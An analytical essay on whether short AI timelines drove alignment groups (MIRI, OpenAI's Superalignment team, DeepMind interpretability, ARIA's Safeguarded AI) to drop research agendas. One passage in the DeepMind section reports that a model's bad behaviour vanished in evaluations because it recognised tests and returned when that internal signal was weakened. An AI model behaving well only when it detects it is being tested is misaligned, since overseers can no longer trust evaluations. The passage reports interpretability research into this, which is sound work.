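The disappointing results came first. A year earlier, MIRI had reported steady progress but few concrete results. If the results had been good, the same deadline would have been a reason to continue. But the deadline probably made MIRI less patient. Many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory and thought someone might rescue the projects. MIRI objected that a rescue would take time away from the search for a better plan, but that objection would be much weaker for a group with 50 years.

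Lack of money doesn't explain the decision, since MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year. It skipped its formal winter fundraiser because support was strong and its plans were unsettled. Some staff left for other work, some tried to rescue the 2017 projects, and others began different experiments. Because MIRI had kept most of the research private, outsiders had little chance of continuing it.

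MIRI also counted a greater willingness to pivot as an improvement. During the pandemic, many of its researchers moved to rural areas and lived together in small groups. They reported shorter feedback cycles, more experiments on the questions they disagreed about, and more pivots as a result. The biggest pivot was the decision to leave the 2017 projects.

### MIRI's move to policy

After two years of looking for a better research plan, MIRI decided to put policy and communication first. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute changed course because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement.

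The launches of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contributed to MIRI's pessimism, because they impressed some staff more than expected. The public reaction gave it hope. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown was the most-read piece on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the US Senate's majority leader opened a forum on AI by asking guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI might well have done more policy work after such a year even if its timelines had stayed the same.

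MIRI's timelines were also longer than its update might suggest. In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of its researchers, the median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6. Nine years would be enough to finish the 36-month agenda in the earlier restart example, even after three restarts with no carry-over. MIRI's pessimism therefore depended at least as much on how long it thought alignment would take as on its timelines. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, but should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On that view, nine more years of ordinary research, or perhaps even 20, would help little.

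People with similar timelines could disagree with MIRI's decision. One commenter thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, and perhaps much sooner. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had looked for original approaches, many of them with the same assumptions, and so considered their failure weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Lisa Thiergart, who contributed to the update, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength over the medium and long term, and that it should shift towards technical work that regulators could use.

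In June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, whose line of research had been part of MIRI since 2013. MIRI explained that AI capabilities had advanced quickly, and that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". It had considered changing the team's focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided a complete separation made more sense.

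Doubts about agent foundations itself, as well as the short deadline, seem to have led MIRI to stop supporting it. In a discussion under the announcement, one commenter pointed out that a halt is useful only if people do something with the extra time, and asked why MIRI would stop supporting research that a halt would make more valuable. A reply on MIRI's behalf said that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though they were glad it existed. So its leaders did not want to fund this agenda even in the future MIRI was campaigning for, in which researchers would have much more time.

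Again, a lack of funding does not seem to have forced the decision. MIRI (2024) had about two years of reserves, according to a summary of its end-of-year update.

The separation took up a lot of research time, even for people who wanted to continue the same work. Abram Demski, who did not change course when MIRI did, wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month (*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, 2024). Taking part in the decision, and later applying for grants and jobs, had consumed much of his research time in the first half of the year.

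Another commenter, who was advising the team, initially drafted an open letter against the separation. The commenter wanted this kind of research to be ready when AI systems could help finish it. Nesov makes the same argument for long agendas. After talking to the team, the commenter concluded that the team would be better off raising its own money and setting its own direction than staying in an organisation that had lost hope in the team's work. The researchers had not yet agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, and two people in the discussion thought nobody should force one on them.

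### A four-year plan that lasted ten months

OpenAI started its Superalignment team because it thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set a goal of working out within four years how to steer AI systems much smarter than people, which would leave a few years to spare at most. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

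The team lasted ten months, less than a quarter of its planned time. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI was moving the team's work into its other research teams. The company told Bloomberg that this would help it achieve its safety goals, according to Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more*.

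Leike gave a different account, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and criticising the company for giving too little computing power to the problem. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. One source said that nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The team got its computing power from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter.

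Neither the anonymous sources nor Leike, who had just resigned in protest, are neutral, but their accounts agree, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't address the missing computing power. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* adds that Sutskever had disagreed with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, about the pace of AI development.

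A short timeline was the reason for starting the agenda, and a conflict within the company was the main reason it ended. Competition to build AI quickly may have contributed to that conflict, but none of these accounts suggests that researchers left because they thought the agenda would take too long.

OpenAI put its co-founder John Schulman in charge of its alignment research, but he left within three months. In August, Fortune (2024) named him among eight recent departures, along with Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Much of the agenda seems to have moved to a competitor, Anthropic, where Leike now works. The company's 2026 experiments on training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision address much the same problem that Superalignment was set up to solve.

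### A method that did not work well enough

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course twice in 2025. The first change concerned a single method, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that researchers train to break up a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people could understand. The team spent much of 2024 improving these autoencoders, then tested whether they were useful for a practical task.

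In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples, then tested them on requests disguised with unfamiliar tricks. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the model's activity, was almost perfect. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the disguised requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

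Smith and colleagues wrote that this alone would not have changed their plans. They added, however, that others had also found negative results, and that if the method were a real breakthrough, it should not have been so hard to find a use for it. One of these other studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple methods did about as well even where autoencoders had seemed promising, such as in spotting poor-quality datasets. The two studies are not fully independent, since two of the DeepMind researchers worked on both.

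The team attributed its decision to these results. It stopped most of its fundamental work on autoencoders but kept them as a tool, and said it might return to that work if someone solved their main problems. This was an ordinary scientific pivot that even a team expecting AGI in 2080 should have considered.

The second, broader change came in December, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team would now pick problems that seemed important for making AGI go well and use whatever method solved them, however simple. Progress towards the old goal had disappointed the team, and newer models had made it possible to study other questions.

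Its main example came from Anthropic. When researchers there tested the model Sonnet 4.5, its rate of bad behaviour had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When they weakened the internal signal associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. The signal that worked best came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

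Timelines were one reason for this change. The team thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough to give extra weight to work that would be useful by then. It also argued that research with frequent feedback makes faster progress even if AGI is 20 years away, and that either argument was enough to support much of its approach. By its own account, then, it would probably have made a similar change with a longer timeline. This is believable because the team had already seen, from its earlier results on autoencoders, how long it could work without learning whether a method was useful.

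### Two-week trials

The DeepMind team also recommends dropping unpromising projects quickly. When its researchers explore something out of curiosity, they aim to find out within two weeks whether it is working. If they have no objective test of their insights by then, they should usually move on. They may extend the trial, but only for another fixed period and preferably only once.

A researcher who follows this rule could begin as many as 26 projects in a year, but several of them may address the same problem. The team also recommends spending two weeks on one approach to a hard problem and then trying another. The researcher keeps her goal, her tools and most of her knowledge, so she loses little time getting up to speed. Changing approach often is compatible with a long agenda, and may be the best way to pursue one.

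Some ideas need longer than two weeks. The DeepMind team describes a project led by Christina Lu, with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, that began with a vague question about what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers tried various things for a month or two before they found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to represent it. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group is justified in exploring for longer because it has unusually good judgment and early access to new models. That may be true, but researchers can't easily tell in advance whether their own judgment is good enough to justify doing the same.

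One commenter raised a more basic objection, that asking how a project will make AGI go well within ten years may steer researchers away from the most important discoveries, whose uses nobody can predict. The commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have passed this test. The team concedes that aggressive time limits might sacrifice breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. But it argues that researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. That advice depends on what everyone else is doing, and the team finds it hard to tell whether too many people are working on reverse-engineering.

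### When AI progress replaced part of the plan

The clearest case of faster AI progress ending a planned line of work comes from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The original plan had three parts: a mathematical toolkit for proving that AI-produced designs are safe, new machine-learning systems that could use the toolkit, and demonstrations in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials.

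The second part was to cost £18 million, nearly a third of the budget. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered the whole sum to one organisation, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. ARIA had already funded up to five teams for three and a half months each to prepare proposals. ARIA then stopped the selection.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that he would probably not have funded any of the applicants. A colleague suggested stopping immediately, an option that hadn't occurred to him, and he agreed.

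ARIA dropped this work because AI companies would probably do much of it anyway, not because it would finish too late. The reasoning was sensible, and Dalrymple at least based his decision on a trend across four or five models rather than a single release. But the teams lost a lot of effort. If all five completed the first phase, they spent 17.5 team-months on proposals for a grant that no longer exists, not counting applicants from outside that phase. Some of their ideas may be useful elsewhere.

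According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also cancelled the next round of demonstrations in energy, health and similar areas, and decided to concentrate on cybersecurity. The original plan was based on the assumption, which proved wrong, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple said shorter timelines were a reason to make an impact sooner, which is easier in information technology because feedback comes faster. Existing demonstration projects could continue to their scheduled end.

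ARIA kept the mathematical toolkit, which looks like the part of the programme that would take longest to become useful, and broadened it to cover software, hardware and systems of several AI agents. The toolkit's researchers kept their contracts, funding and objectives. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* argues that an hour of AI coding now yields more software than months of work by a human team once did, while people's ability to check it has not kept up. Faster progress therefore made the toolkit more valuable, even though it made another part of the programme redundant. This suggests that short timelines do not always favour the quickest project.

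The programme has also shortened its working cycles. In the autumn 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build security software in eight-week sprints, and a separate group attacks each finished system. The checks are frequent but the overall goal stays the same, as with DeepMind's two-week trials.

### Agendas that continued

Some researchers have heard the same forecasts and kept their agendas. Christiano is still working on his theoretical backup plan, although he also became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, where his work could be useful much sooner. Wentworth has also stayed with theory, which fits his view that most differences between timelines shouldn't affect research.

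Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is an example of an agenda that lasted even as institutions changed. It concerns how an agent should reason when none of the hypotheses it can consider is true. MIRI named the theory among its most interesting public work of 2020, the year MIRI gave up on its 2017 projects. The Israeli nonprofit ALTER (2024) reported that by mid-2024 researchers were applying the theory to quantum physics and MATS fellows had used it to study bargaining. ALTER also welcomed ARIA's new funding for mathematical work on AI.

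These agendas had two advantages over MIRI's 2017 projects. Their researchers published as they went, so others could join, and a few people could continue the work without much computing power. Superalignment needed a share of one company's chips, so it could not continue in the same form after the company decided not to provide that share.

A group may continue an agenda that isn't succeeding. MIRI's staff worked on the 2017 projects for more than three years before concluding that the projects had largely failed. During most of that time, an outsider would have seen a group patiently pursuing a long agenda.

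### What lists of agendas can show

A handful of cases isn't enough to estimate how often alignment groups switch agendas. An evaluator could compare yearly surveys of the field, such as *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), which describes research agendas and names some people associated with each, and count how many agendas in one edition reappear in the next. But the count would be hard to interpret, because an agenda can disappear from a list without anyone abandoning it.

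Infra-Bayesianism appeared in MIRI's report in 2020 and in ALTER's in 2024. ALTER then announced that it was separating the work from its own activities, so a reader who followed either organisation's updates might think the work had ended. Similarly, MIRI ended its agent foundations work in 2024, but the researchers left intending to continue independently.

Comparing lists from different years can also make one change look like two. The 2025 review lists Neel Nanda of DeepMind under pragmatic interpretability. If an earlier list had placed him under reverse-engineering, a simple comparison would count one agenda abandoned and another begun, although his team says that its skills and tools have transferred well. The names are also a poor guide to who is doing the work, since the same entry includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

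An evaluator could also miss churn if a broad label such as "interpretability" stayed on every list for ten years while everyone working under it started again every six months. To measure churn, an evaluator would need to track people and results as well as names, and check whether later papers build on earlier ones.

### How much timelines explain

The table gives a judgment of whether each change would have happened under a longer timeline, based on the groups' statements and the reporting on them.

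| Change | Length of the earlier work | Main cause | Likely under a longer timeline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI leaves its 2017 projects | More than 3 years | Slow progress | Yes, but perhaps later |
| MIRI parts with its agent foundations team | About 11 years | Little hope in the agenda, and a move to policy | Uncertain |
| OpenAI dissolves Superalignment | 10 months | Conflict over resources and direction | Yes |
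| DeepMind reduces autoencoder work | A little over a year | Negative results | Yes |
| DeepMind gives up full reverse-engineering | Several years | Disappointing progress and new opportunities | Probably |
| ARIA cancels its machine-learning grant | Preparatory phase only | AI progress faster than expected | Probably not |

Timelines were a stated reason for at least three of the six changes, but they were probably decisive in only one or two. The ARIA case also shows why cause is hard to establish, since better AI models shorten people's timelines and also make some research unnecessary and other research possible. If a group changes course after an impressive release, the new model may have changed its agenda directly, as well as its forecast. Suppose ARIA had expected AI to stop improving just after learning to do the work in the cancelled grant. ARIA would have had a very long timeline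 for transformative AI, but still a good reason to cancel the grant.

The groups' own explanations may be biased, but it isn't obvious in which direction. A leader might rather blame a deadline than admit that an idea failed, yet MIRI and DeepMind both wrote openly about failure. OpenAI's account of Superalignment is the least informative of the six, and we know more about that case only because people who left or spoke anonymously contradicted it.

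These cases are also not a random sample, because organisations with public funding, large teams or well-known leaders have to explain why they change course. An individual researcher who reads a new forecast doesn't publish a strategy update, whether they drop their theory or carry on with it. Timelines could easily have more influence on individual decisions, since no committee has to approve them. The best way to find out would be to ask the people named in a survey from a few years ago, including those who no longer appear in such surveys, what they are working on now and why they switched, if they did.
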